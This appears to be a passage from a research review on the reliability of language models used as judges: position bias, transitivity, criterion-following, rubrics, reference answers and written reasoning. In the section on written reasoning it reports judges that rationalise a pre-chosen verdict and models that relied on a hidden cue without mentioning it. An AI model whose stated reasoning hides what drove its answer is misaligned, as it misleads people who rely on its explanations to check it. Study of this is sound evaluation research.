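Every model was much less consistent on the hard sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current judges may do better.

IPI mixes position bias with chance, because the judge evaluated each order only once, at its default temperature. Chance alone can make a judge contradict itself on at most two thirds of the pairs, the rate for a judge that ignores position and picks A, B or a tie at random. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, had an IPI of 0.815 on the hard sets, so position must have influenced some of its verdicts.

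Training a model as a judge usually made it more consistent. On the hard sets, the 7B version of Prometheus 2 had an IPI of 0.592, against 0.765 for its base model, and M-Prometheus had 0.528, also lower than its base, Qwen2.5-7B. Of the six trained judges, only JudgeLRM-3B did worse than its base, with 0.757 against 0.687. But even the best of the six, Skywork-Critic, had a higher IPI (0.440) than Qwen3-4B (0.388), a small general model not trained as a judge. A newer base model may therefore help more than judge training. Other changes also helped, such as having the judge apply one fixed rubric to all the answer pairs for a question.

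The human figures come from twenty graduate students who compared answers to 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could rely on memory. A conflict may therefore mean only that two people preferred different answers. The figures support the team's warning that one person's label is an unreliable standard, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more consistent than a person, because nobody tested whether the same person would give the same verdict twice.

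For the last two columns of the table, Feng and colleagues had the judge score each answer twice, then checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. Agreement on the hard sets was only 20% to 42% across the 13 models. They attribute this to a poorly calibrated internal scale. Tied scores probably also explain much of the low agreement, since six answers from one model will often get the same score. Ties would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons matched its scores less often than Llama 3.1 8B's did, although Gemini's comparisons were far more consistent.

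### Do the verdicts form a ranking?

TOV looks like a test of transitivity, but most of it repeats what IPI has already measured. No ranking can fit two conflicting verdicts on the same pair, so each such pair forces at least one change. With 15 pairs per question,

TOV ≥ 15 × IPI.

On the hard sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro's TOV is 4.08 changes per question, and its conflicting pairs alone require 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of them. Only the remaining 0.33 come from preferences that are consistent in both orders, or nearly so, but don't fit a ranking. On the easy sets, the remainder is about 0.01.

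Brocai and Becker found the same overlap when they had six judges compare school texts and student essays. After they combined the verdicts from both orders, the rate of full cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) rounded to 0.0%. In nearly all the violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These made up 4% to 29% of all sets of three and were more common when more verdicts depended on order (a correlation of 0.93).

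This pattern can be reasonable. A judge may be unable to distinguish an explanation worth 3.0 from one worth 3.4, or one worth 3.4 from one worth 3.8, and still correctly choose the 3.8 explanation over the 3.0 one.

Kim and colleagues tested transitivity more directly by checking how often a judge that preferred B to A and C to B also preferred C to A. The 7B version of Prometheus 2 did so in 97.6% of cases and the 8x7B version in 96.75%, compared with 96.2% for Claude 3 Opus and 95.7% for GPT-4-1106. The figures for the two base models were 87.1% and 90.45%. A judge that picked at random would score 50%.

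The responses in this test came from the same kind of data as Prometheus 2's training set, so they had a clear intended order that the Prometheus 2 judges had learned to recognise. The high figures therefore don't show how these judges would rank five good drafts of similar quality. A judge can also be perfectly transitive while ranking responses by length instead of quality.

Non-transitive preferences matter most when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed baseline. If the judge's preferences contain cycles, the ranking depends on which model is the baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces the problem to both position bias and the judge's reasoning. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results made the rankings more robust.

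### Why a flip on a close pair costs little

Brocai and Becker question whether such inconsistency is a good reason to reject a judge. They argue that flips happen mostly between items of similar quality, where they do little harm to a ranking.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of Δ between the strengths of two items means that

P(stronger wins) / P(weaker wins) = e^Δ.

With a gap of 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, or 1.1 times as often as the weaker one, so an upset is hardly evidence of a bad judge. With a gap of 3, the stronger item wins 95.3% of the time, or 20 times as often as the weaker one, so an upset is a strong sign of an error.

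This alone doesn't prove that the flip does little harm to the ranking. When the judge compares every pair of items equally often, the fitted strengths depend only on how many comparisons each item wins, and a flip moves one win from one item to the other however far apart they are. The difference between close and distant pairs appears over many flips.

Suppose a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger item's expected share of wins drops from 52.5% to 51.5%, because the reversals go in both directions and almost cancel. With a gap of 3, it drops from 95.3% to about 77%, because nearly every reversal takes a win from the stronger item. An analyst who fitted the model to those verdicts alone would estimate the gap as ln(77/23), or 1.2, instead of 3.

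The damage to the ranking also depends on how far an item moves. In a list of ten, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation with the true order from 1 to 0.988, while swapping the first and last items lowers it to 0.018.

Brocai and Becker illustrated this with simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time but erred on different pairs. Judges that made more of their errors on distant pairs produced worse rankings.

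They then tested six real judges on 200 texts from CLEAR and 200 student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. The judges were small and medium-sized models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often four of them chose the same CLEAR text in both orders, and how well their rankings correlated with the teachers' ranking. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ranking, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

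| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, close | Consistent, far | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B ranked the texts nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano, although it contradicted itself on 78% of the pairs when the order was swapped, which would make it look almost useless by the usual check. When its verdicts conflicted, it always favoured the first text, so running both orders turned those pairs into ties. Its consistent verdicts, which were more common on distant pairs, were enough to put the texts in a reasonable order. GPT-5.4-nano was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini on close pairs but produced a clearly worse ranking.

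Across all 12 combinations of judge and corpus, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on far pairs, but only 0.245 with consistency on close pairs. Its correlation with consistency on all pairs together was 0.559, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing five measures.

That last result is weak evidence that overall consistency is uninformative. With 12 data points, only a very strong correlation could pass the test, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, and the points come from just six judges. There is still good evidence that far pairs are the better guide.

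Consistency on far pairs is also difficult to measure in practice, because a developer must first know which pairs are far apart. In this study that information came from a human ranking, and anyone who has such a ranking can compare the judge's ranking with it directly.

### When instability matters

The reply by Brocai and Becker holds best for a developer who wants to rank many items, runs both orders and doesn't care much about the order of neighbouring items. Ayyagari's repeated runs support it when verdicts change at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but every run put the same models in the top one, top three and top five. For all four judges, no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it.

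Closely ranked models did change places. Gemini put Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Llama 3.3 70B in six of ten identical runs and behind it in the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was noisier. When two of its runs on one benchmark were compared, they had different models in the top three more than half the time. More votes would make these rankings more stable but would not settle which of two similar models is better. On the same benchmark, six of the nine gaps between adjacent models in Gemini's ranking were too small to be reliable, and Ayyagari found that this would be true even with a perfectly repeatable judge. With only 500 prompts, choosing different ones could change the order.

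Errors also don't cancel out when they lean one way. If a judge decides close calls in favour of markdown, a model that always uses markdown gains a little on every close pair, and more comparisons make its undeserved lead look more certain. Position bias has the same effect in a benchmark that always puts the baseline first. It may leave the ranking of the other models largely intact, because they all gain or lose together, but it can change which of them appear to beat the baseline.

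The reply doesn't help someone who has to choose between two close responses, because there is no larger ranking in which a wrong choice could average out. On the hard version of SAGE, which comes nearest to this situation, even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the pairs. Running the comparison in both orders at least shows the user which choices are doubtful. If the two responses are about equally good, either will do. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as developers compare leading models that perform almost equally well.

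Two responses can also look alike but differ in a way that matters. Suppose one version of the rainbow explanation says that blue light bounces around the most, and another is identical except that it correctly says violet. A judge of general quality may find them almost equal, but if the criterion is accuracy, it should prefer the second. JudgeBench consists of such pairs, and GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of them when the order of the responses was swapped. In each of those cases, it chose the wrong answer or failed to pick a winner in at least one order.

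## Does a stated criterion or reference control the verdict?

A judge's verdicts can be perfectly stable even when it applies a different criterion from the one in its prompt. When Tripathi and colleagues told judges to assess format alone, a more assertive tone still swayed the verdicts. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this failure because the response that is better overall is usually also better on the stated criterion.

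A stricter test keeps the same two responses and changes only the criterion. With the two explanations of the blue sky, the judge should switch its choice when the criterion changes from accuracy to suitability for a ten-year-old. A judge that ignores the criterion picks the same response both times, so it is right only once. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but it is never right under both criteria, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

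Many studies publish only the judge's accuracy under each criterion, p₁ and p₂. From these, readers can tell only that the share of pairs the judge gets right under both criteria lies between p₁ + p₂ − 1 and the smaller of the two accuracies. If both accuracies are 80%, that share is between 60% and 80%.

### One pair, two criteria

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of responses and, for each pair, two criteria that favour opposite responses. In one example, the instruction is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favours nutritional and historical facts, and the second favours attention to the food industry's economics. On a sample of 100, people chose the intended response 97% of the time.

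Prometheus 2 7B, the only judge in the study that compared the responses side by side, scored 50.3% without a criterion and 79.9% with one. GPT-4 Turbo, which rated each response alone, reached 90.1%. The criterion clearly affected both judges' verdicts, but Prometheus 2 still got a fifth of these fairly easy cases wrong, even though it was trained for custom criteria. On Preference Bench, the criterion made almost no difference to Prometheus 2, which scored 95.0% without it and 95.1% with it, so its high score there is not evidence that it follows criteria.

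The judges did better when the prompt named the quality than when it described the user. When the prompt described who had asked and why, Prometheus 2 fell to 67.5% and GPT-4 Turbo to 74.8%, although people still scored 95%.

Pitis and colleagues also gave the judges a criterion that called for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses. A judge that followed this criterion would reverse nearly all its choices on Preference Bench. Prometheus 2 still chose the originally better response 71.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the difference may be due to the criterion's wording, which is better suited to a judge that rates responses than to one that picks a winner.

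Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested this on pairs of responses that users had voted on. Without seeing the vote, GPT-4o read both responses and wrote criteria under which each would win. GPT-4.1 chose the intended response 95.7% of the time when the criteria agreed with the user's vote and 89.3% of the time when they opposed it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. The judges seem to share the users' taste and to follow criteria less reliably when they conflict with it.

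Training can remove that pull. A 4B model that Jia and colleagues trained on such pairs scored 97.0% and 97.5%. A version trained to score each response separately scored only 78.4% and 76.0%, perhaps because a criterion such as "more detailed" is hard to apply to one response alone. These conditions are generous, though, because GPT-4o was given both responses when it wrote the criteria, so some criteria may closely describe the intended winner.

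The hardest test, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), uses questions about images. Nine doctoral students provided the labels by comparing pairs of responses on one general criterion at a time, such as clarity or freedom from factual errors. In 782 cases, two criteria favoured different responses to the same question. A judge got credit for such a case only if it agreed with the students under both criteria. Of 25 judges, GPT-4o did best on open-ended questions, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did best on reasoning problems.

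| Judge | Test | Right under both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge that ignores the criterion | any | 0% |
| Random choice | any | 25% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Pitis and colleagues | about 60–80% |
| GPT-4.1 | Jia and colleagues | 85–89% |
| Trained 4B judge | Jia and colleagues | 95–97% |
| GPT-4o | Xiong and colleagues, open-ended | 44.9% |
| o4-mini | Xiong and colleagues, reasoning | 65.8% |

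(The ranges follow from the accuracies under each criterion.)

The low figures in the last two rows come mainly from errors in judging each quality, and don't mean that these judges ignored the criterion. GPT-4o was right on 69.6% of single criteria in the open-ended part. If its errors on two criteria were unrelated, it would match 0.696², or 48%, of the conflicts, which is close to its actual result. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 65%. The pairs were difficult because Xiong and colleagues had dropped those on which three strong judges agreed.

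UnifiedReward-7B, a judge trained on overall preferences, had 55.2% accuracy on single criteria. If its errors were unrelated, it would have matched about 30% of the conflicts between criteria, but it matched only 8.4%. On 83.5% of the open-ended questions with a conflict, it chose the same response under every criterion. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on about a third of them.

Some benchmarks of criterion-following can't detect this failure. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs in which only one response meets a stated principle. But a reward model, a model trained only to score responses, got 89.5% without seeing the principle. In RABench, from *RewardAnything* (2025), other models write new responses for each principle, so a judge never sees the same responses under opposing principles. GPT-4.1's score of 82.5% on RABench shows that it can rank responses under many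 principles, but not that it would reverse a verdict if the principle changed.

In absolute scoring, it is also useful to change something irrelevant to the criterion and check whether the score stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers in score rubrics but kept the description of each level, so the scores should have been the same once converted back to the original scale. Agreement did not improve in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it often fell by more than the judges' normal variation. Pairwise verdicts avoid this problem because they don't use numbered levels.

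### When criteria pull in different directions

Many prompts list several criteria. Suppose a prompt asks the judge to compare two explanations of why the sky is blue on accuracy and suitability for a ten-year-old. If one explanation is more accurate and the other more suitable, the list alone doesn't determine which is better overall, however well the judge assesses each quality.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do in this position. They generated answers to simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11, and used a program to check each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 200 pairs, each answer beat the other on at least one of these points. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, judged every pair in both orders. When the prompt didn't specify how to weigh the points, the model picked a winner in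 176 of 400 judgments, and 119 of those didn't include the weighting it had assumed. When the prompt allowed a winner only if that answer was no worse than the other on every point, the model never picked one. The output format also changed between the two prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 176 to 0.

Weaker judges didn't always follow such a rule. Six open models, without extended reasoning, saw only a list of which answer had won each point. The rule banned majority voting, but they still named winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the one that had won the majority of points.

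A clear rule controls how the judge combines its assessments, but the assessments may still differ from people's. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses on which four people agreed that neither response was better on every count. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. Each winner followed from the model's assessments of which response was more helpful, truthful or harmless, but those assessments differed from the ones the four people shared.

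Much of the disagreement between judges also comes from weighting the same qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities. Excluding two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on the separate qualities 85.9% of the time. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home-workout plans was better overall. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

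Judges agreed less about factual accuracy, at 64.2%. This is partly a selection effect, because judges who make different overall choices will tend to disagree about the qualities that weigh heavily in those choices.

Listing criteria in a prompt doesn't give the user control over their weights. Cao and colleagues compared a rubric of six qualities with a formula that combined the judge's separate verdicts on each quality, using weights learned from labelled examples. The formula agreed better with the labels for three of four judges and trailed by 0.07 points for the fourth. Someone without labels could set the weights by hand, or at least state the priorities. *RewardAnything* found that principles worked best when they ranked the goals clearly and set out structured rules.

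Asking about each criterion in a separate call also keeps the other criteria from affecting the verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one item shifts with the other items it assesses in the same call, even though the response is the same. People show a similar bias, called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence in essay scores that this effect is stronger in LLM judges than in trained graders, though it treats the question as unresolved.

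### One rubric for every pair

Even without several explicit criteria, a judge may apply different standards to different pairs. It might favor exactness when comparing the wavelength explanation with response C (the sky reflects the sea), but plain words when comparing it with the rainbow explanation. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference" and suspect that it causes much of the inconsistency they measured with SAGE.

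Using a fixed rubric reduced a judge's inconsistency, but most of it remained. The judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. Local inconsistency (IPI), which counts conflicts between verdicts when the order of a pair is swapped, fell by 16.1%. Global inconsistency (TOV), the number of verdicts that would have to change to fit one ranking, fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so an IPI of 0.388 would fall to 0.326.

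The numbers fit the explanation less well than they seem to. A standard that shifts from pair to pair should produce verdicts that don't fit a single ranking, but not conflicts between the two orders of the same pair. Yet those conflicts, which IPI measures, fell more than TOV did. Qwen3-4B, for example, had an IPI of 0.388 and a TOV of 6.08 on the hard sets. Conflicts between orders account for at least 15 × 0.388 = 5.82 of those 6.08 changes, which leaves 0.26. Reducing IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0% lowers these figures to 4.88 and 5.41, which leaves 0.53, so the part of the inconsistency that best fits a shifting standard would have grown.

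A simpler explanation is that the rubric gives the judge something definite to look for in a close pair, so the order of the answers matters less. Feng and colleagues' account could still be right if a judge takes its standard from whichever answer it reads first. Having the judge write a new rubric for each pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Feng and colleagues point out that TOV sets a minimum number of errors, because contradictory verdicts can't all be right. A judge with a TOV of 4 on a question has made at least 4 errors in its 30 verdicts, but a judge with a TOV of 0 could have got all 30 wrong by ranking the six answers exactly backwards.

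More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, TOV had a rank correlation of 0.879 with the error rate on questions with known preferences. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that a rubric which makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

### Where criteria come from

For *ProfBench* (2025), people with professional training wrote criteria so specific that the judge can mark each one as met or not met without seeing the original task. For the question of why the sky is blue, such a criterion might be "States that violet light scatters more than blue." This criterion contains the fact that the judge would otherwise need from a reference answer, but someone has to write a new list of criteria for every task.

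It takes less work to let the judge write its own criteria, as in the SAGE experiment. RM-R1, a judge from 2025, also writes a rubric before it compares responses.

Contrastive methods start from a pair in which one response is known to be better. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) describes OpenRubrics as generating criteria from the preferred and rejected responses, then keeping those consistent with the preference. Comparing the responses highlights qualities that separate them, but it can also produce a criterion that merely fits the known winner.

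Such criteria can look much better than they are if they are written with the winner already known. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a likely context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, which raised Prometheus 2's agreement with users from 70.6% to 73.7%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's preference before writing the context, agreement rose to 77.9%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, agreement was 72.0% without a context, 77.1% with the first kind and 85.8% with the second. Only the smaller gains are available for a new pair, because nobody yet knows which response the user prefers.

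*RLBFF* takes its criteria from what people wrote about responses, and it has a baseline without criteria. The method has five steps:

1. Three people write feedback on a response.
2. A language model extracts principles from the feedback, such as "clarity", and records whether the response meets each one. It must quote the words that support the principle.
3. A program removes principles whose quotations don't appear in the feedback, along with those the response meets only partially.
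4. It keeps a principle only if all three people raised something close to it. This is by far the strictest filter and reduces about 1.2 million principles to 100,000.
5. A 70B Llama model learns to answer yes or no when it sees an instruction, a response and a principle. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers becomes the score.

The resulting model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench. A reward model trained on the same instructions and responses without the principles scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The gains of 5.1 and 7.4 points depend partly on choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. With "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout, the model scored 81.9% and 70.9%, which reduced the gains to 3.4 and 2.0 points. The model scores each response alone, so its gains may not carry over to pairwise comparison.

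*CriterAlign* (2026) applies generated criteria to pairs of programming responses. The judge compares both responses on each criterion and splits any tied criterion into narrower ones. It then repeats each comparison in the opposite order and discards criteria on which the verdict changes. In a final call, the judge weighs the remaining criteria, since a large difference in correctness may matter more than several small ones in style. Swapping the order removes unstable evidence, but the judge still decides how much each remaining criterion counts, as in the conflicts that Pan and colleagues studied.

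*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that rubrics raise accuracy on ordinary examples but lower it on adversarial ones. A rubric can lead the judge to ignore whatever it leaves out. If the rubric for the blue sky example covers only vocabulary and length, a judge could follow it faithfully and still choose response C.

### What a reference answer adds

The *Prometheus 2* paper provides the clearest test of a reference answer. Kim and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt for absolute scoring and measured how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores on FLASK, a benchmark of responses scored by people. The correlation fell from 0.679 to 0.616 for GPT-4-1106 and from 0.555 to 0.411 for Prometheus 2 8x7B.

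The weaker judge lost more than twice as much, probably in part because it was less able to work out a good answer by itself. But Prometheus 2 had learned to score from examples that always included a reference, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar. The experiment can't separate these two causes. M-Prometheus, whose new training data included a reference only half the time, should be less sensitive to its removal.

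There is less evidence for pairwise comparison. Jayarao and colleagues list a high-quality reference among the additions that can make pairwise verdicts more reliable, but the loss on FLASK doesn't show how large that benefit is. It could well be smaller than in absolute scoring, where the judge has to notice every error because each one should lower the score. A pairwise judge needs the reference only where the responses differ, and there one response may already supply the fact missing from the other.

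A reference answer should help most when the judge can detect that two responses conflict but can't determine which is right. For example, two versions of the rainbow explanation might disagree only on whether blue or violet scatters more. If the criterion is suitability for a ten-year-old, a reference that settles this point could bias the verdict toward the response that shares more facts with it.

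Even a correct and detailed reference may not be enough to make a judge grade accurately. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges graded 224 exam answers by high-school students. For each of the 14 problems, they had a reference solution and a rubric with marks for each step. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.7% of the answers and was off by two marks or more on 28.7%. The best of the four, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was only slightly better, at 37.9% and 26.3%. The rubric was clear enough for people to apply, since a second human grader, who marked 50 of the answers, gave the same mark as the first on 82% and was never off by two.

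The judges did better when language models imitating students had answered the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 67.6% of these answers. Since the problems and the marking scheme were the same, the difficulty came from the students' work. Mao and colleagues found that students' errors were more varied than language models' errors, and that students' steps were harder for another model to predict.

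They also examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more. In 26, the judge penalised an error by the wrong amount, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved unusual layout or skipped steps. So the judge's main fault was applying the standard in its prompt too loosely, not holding students too rigidly to the reference.

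## Does writing the comparison first improve the verdict?

The judge reads the criterion and the reference answer, then writes contrastive verbal feedback itself before it names a winner. Supporters claim that writing this feedback makes the verdict more accurate, makes it more stable, and gives people something to check or use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a judge that explains every verdict fluently may be no more accurate than one that answers with a single letter, and feedback that doesn't improve the verdict may still help a person catch the judge's mistake.

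### Text that guides a verdict and text that defends one

A judge that must answer immediately can do very little processing first. To compare the two explanations of the blue sky for accuracy, it would have to identify response B's claim that blue light bounces around the most, retrieve the fact that violet scatters more, and weigh that error, all before its first word. If it writes the comparison first, it can state the claim in one sentence, check it in the next, and then base the verdict on the result.

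Let x be the prompt and v a possible piece of feedback. The probability that the judge ends up choosing A is

P(A | x) = Σ P(v | x) × P(A | x, v),

where the sum runs over everything the judge might write. Suppose that the judge would choose A 60% of the time if it answered at once. If writing lets it discover the error about violet, most of its texts will lead to A, and the total might rise to 90%. But if, like a perfect imitator of Prometheus 2's training data, it only defends the response it already favours, the total stays at 60%. Each text sounds equally sure of itself, so a reader who sees only one can't tell which kind of judge wrote it.

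Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on judges that rationalise, describes a measure by Lanham and colleagues that tracks the answer a model would give if it had to stop reasoning early. If the answer is settled before the first sentence, the reasoning did not determine it. Another method gives the model a contrary explanation to see whether its answer follows the text. Even a judge that passes this second test might only be defending a choice it had already made. It could lean towards A, write a case for A and then pick A because of that case, without ever giving B fair consideration.

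Explanations can also omit what determined the answer. The same paper cites experiments in which language models used a hidden cue to reach an answer and didn't mention it in their reasoning. A judge could likewise choose a response for its markdown but write only about its accuracy.

### What readers thought of the contrast

The only direct check of contrastive feedback in the *Prometheus 2* paper is a survey of readers. Kim and colleagues sampled 200 training items, each with a different instruction. They showed five annotators with a background in language processing two texts for each pair of responses: the contrastive feedback GPT-4 had written, and the two older critiques, one for each response, joined together. The annotators preferred the contrastive feedback 88% of the time.

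This is good evidence that people find a comparison more useful to read than two separate reviews. It doesn't show whether writing a comparison makes the verdict more accurate, because GPT-4 was given the winner before it wrote. Prometheus 2 wrote none of the texts. The joined critiques were also a weak baseline, since GPT-4 had written each one to justify a score, without comparing the two responses. Two critiques followed by a sentence weighing them against each other would have been a harder test.

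### When an explanation makes scores worse

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) presents the most sceptical evidence on accuracy. Its argument depends on how a user reads a score from a judge.

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose that it scores the two explanations for suitability, with these probabilities:

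| Response | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow explanation | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Wavelength explanation | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 4 | 3.4 |

The judge normally writes the most probable score, or mode, which here gives a tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, puts the rainbow explanation ahead, so the probabilities reflect a difference that the written score doesn't show.

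Now suppose that the judge first writes a short justification for each score. For the wavelength explanation it writes "clear and well organised, though somewhat technical", then puts 97% of the probability on 4. It does much the same for the rainbow explanation. Both averages are now close to 4, and the difference between them has nearly disappeared. This happens because the probabilities now depend on the one justification the judge happened to write, and no longer reflect the different scores that other justifications could have led to.

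Wang and colleagues tested this with four judges, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench pairs where the human graders were unanimous. The judges gave scores from 1 to 9 or named the better response, with or without a brief explanation first. Ties earned half credit, and each pairwise result combined both orders of the responses. The table shows percent accuracy using the average, without and then with an explanation.

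| Judge | Scoring alone, RewardBench | Scoring alone, MT-Bench | Naming the better, RewardBench | Naming the better, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 83.2 → 83.6 | 90.5 → 88.6 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 81.5 → 78.7 | 68.6 → 74.2 | 76.5 → 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 74.0 → 62.6 | 59.1 → 63.9 | 65.5 → 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 81.6 → 72.1 | 48.8 → 69.7 | 33.4 → 75.4 |

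Explaining first made the three small judges' scores 3 to 11 points less accurate but their comparisons 4 to 42 points more accurate. It changed GPT-4o's accuracy by at most 2 points.

As the example suggests, explanations also narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's scores. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale to 0.3. The wider spread contained useful information. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most probable scores for the two responses tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On those tied pairs, the right response still had the higher average score 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

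A developer who can read only the judge's text would gain little from dropping the explanation. On RewardBench, dropping it improved separate scoring by 6.5 points on average when the researchers used the mean score, but by only 1.4 when they used the most probable score.

The most extreme result is Prometheus 2's 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than chance. Its training examples always put the feedback before the letter, so it isn't used to giving the letter immediately, and the result is weak evidence about judges in general. It does show how much this judge depends on its feedback when it compares responses. However, its best MT-Bench result in the study, 81.6%, came from scoring the responses separately with no explanation.

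Wang and colleagues also tried a format between the two, in which the judge sees both responses and scores each one. The explanation mattered less in this format. Prometheus 2 reached 80.9% on MT-Bench without an explanation and 78.3% with one. Writing two scores may itself work as a small reasoning step before the comparison.

### When reasoning helps

Jayarao and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. The Qwen3 models they tested have a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the team ran the same pairwise prompts with this mode on and off. They showed each RewardBench pair in both orders. For the 4B model, the accuracy figures in percent were:

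| Qwen3 4B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Thinking off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Thinking off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking added about 10.5 points on average, nearly all of it on hard chat and on reasoning problems. It used about 1.8 times as much computation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because combining several runs without thinking used three times as much computation as a single run and added less than a point.

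Safety was the exception, where a rubric beat thinking by almost 8 points. This is probably because a safety verdict depends on a policy, such as when to refuse and how, that a judge can't work out from the two responses. A small judge may also be too weak to benefit from thinking. The 0.6B model scored 48% on safety with thinking on or off, which is no better than guessing.

The 4B model's verdicts also became more stable with thinking. When the order of the answers was swapped, the verdict stayed the same 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. On reasoning problems, thinking raised the figure from 76.4% to 96.4%. A judge that has solved the problem can identify the right answer, so the order affects its verdict less.

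### What could reconcile the two results

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jayarao and colleagues tested only pairwise comparison, and in that format the small judges in Wang and colleagues' study also did better when they wrote the comparison first. Wang and colleagues found losses when judges scored each answer separately, where one written explanation replaces a spread of possible scores.

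If that is the cause, averaging over many explanations should restore the spread. The experiment with 32 sampled scores per response fits this. Whitehouse and colleagues had their judge reason before every score, and averaging the scores made the 70B judge more accurate, even when ties received half credit.

The texts also differ in content. A brief explanation from an ordinary chat model mostly comments on the responses. Developers train thinking models to work through problems and check their steps, so their text can contain a solution that the judge didn't have when it started. This would explain why thinking helped most on reasoning problems and least on ordinary chat. The explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study ran the same judge with no text, a short comment and long reasoning, and read its verdicts both ways in each case.

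### Taking the explanation away

In the SAGE test by Feng and colleagues, judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers prompted the judges to give only the verdict. Most judges became less consistent on both the easy and the hard sets.

On the hard sets, where one model had written all six answers, the effect depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while that of DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, held steady or improved. A possible reason is that explaining a comparison between two very close answers requires naming some difference, and the explanation can exaggerate a small one.

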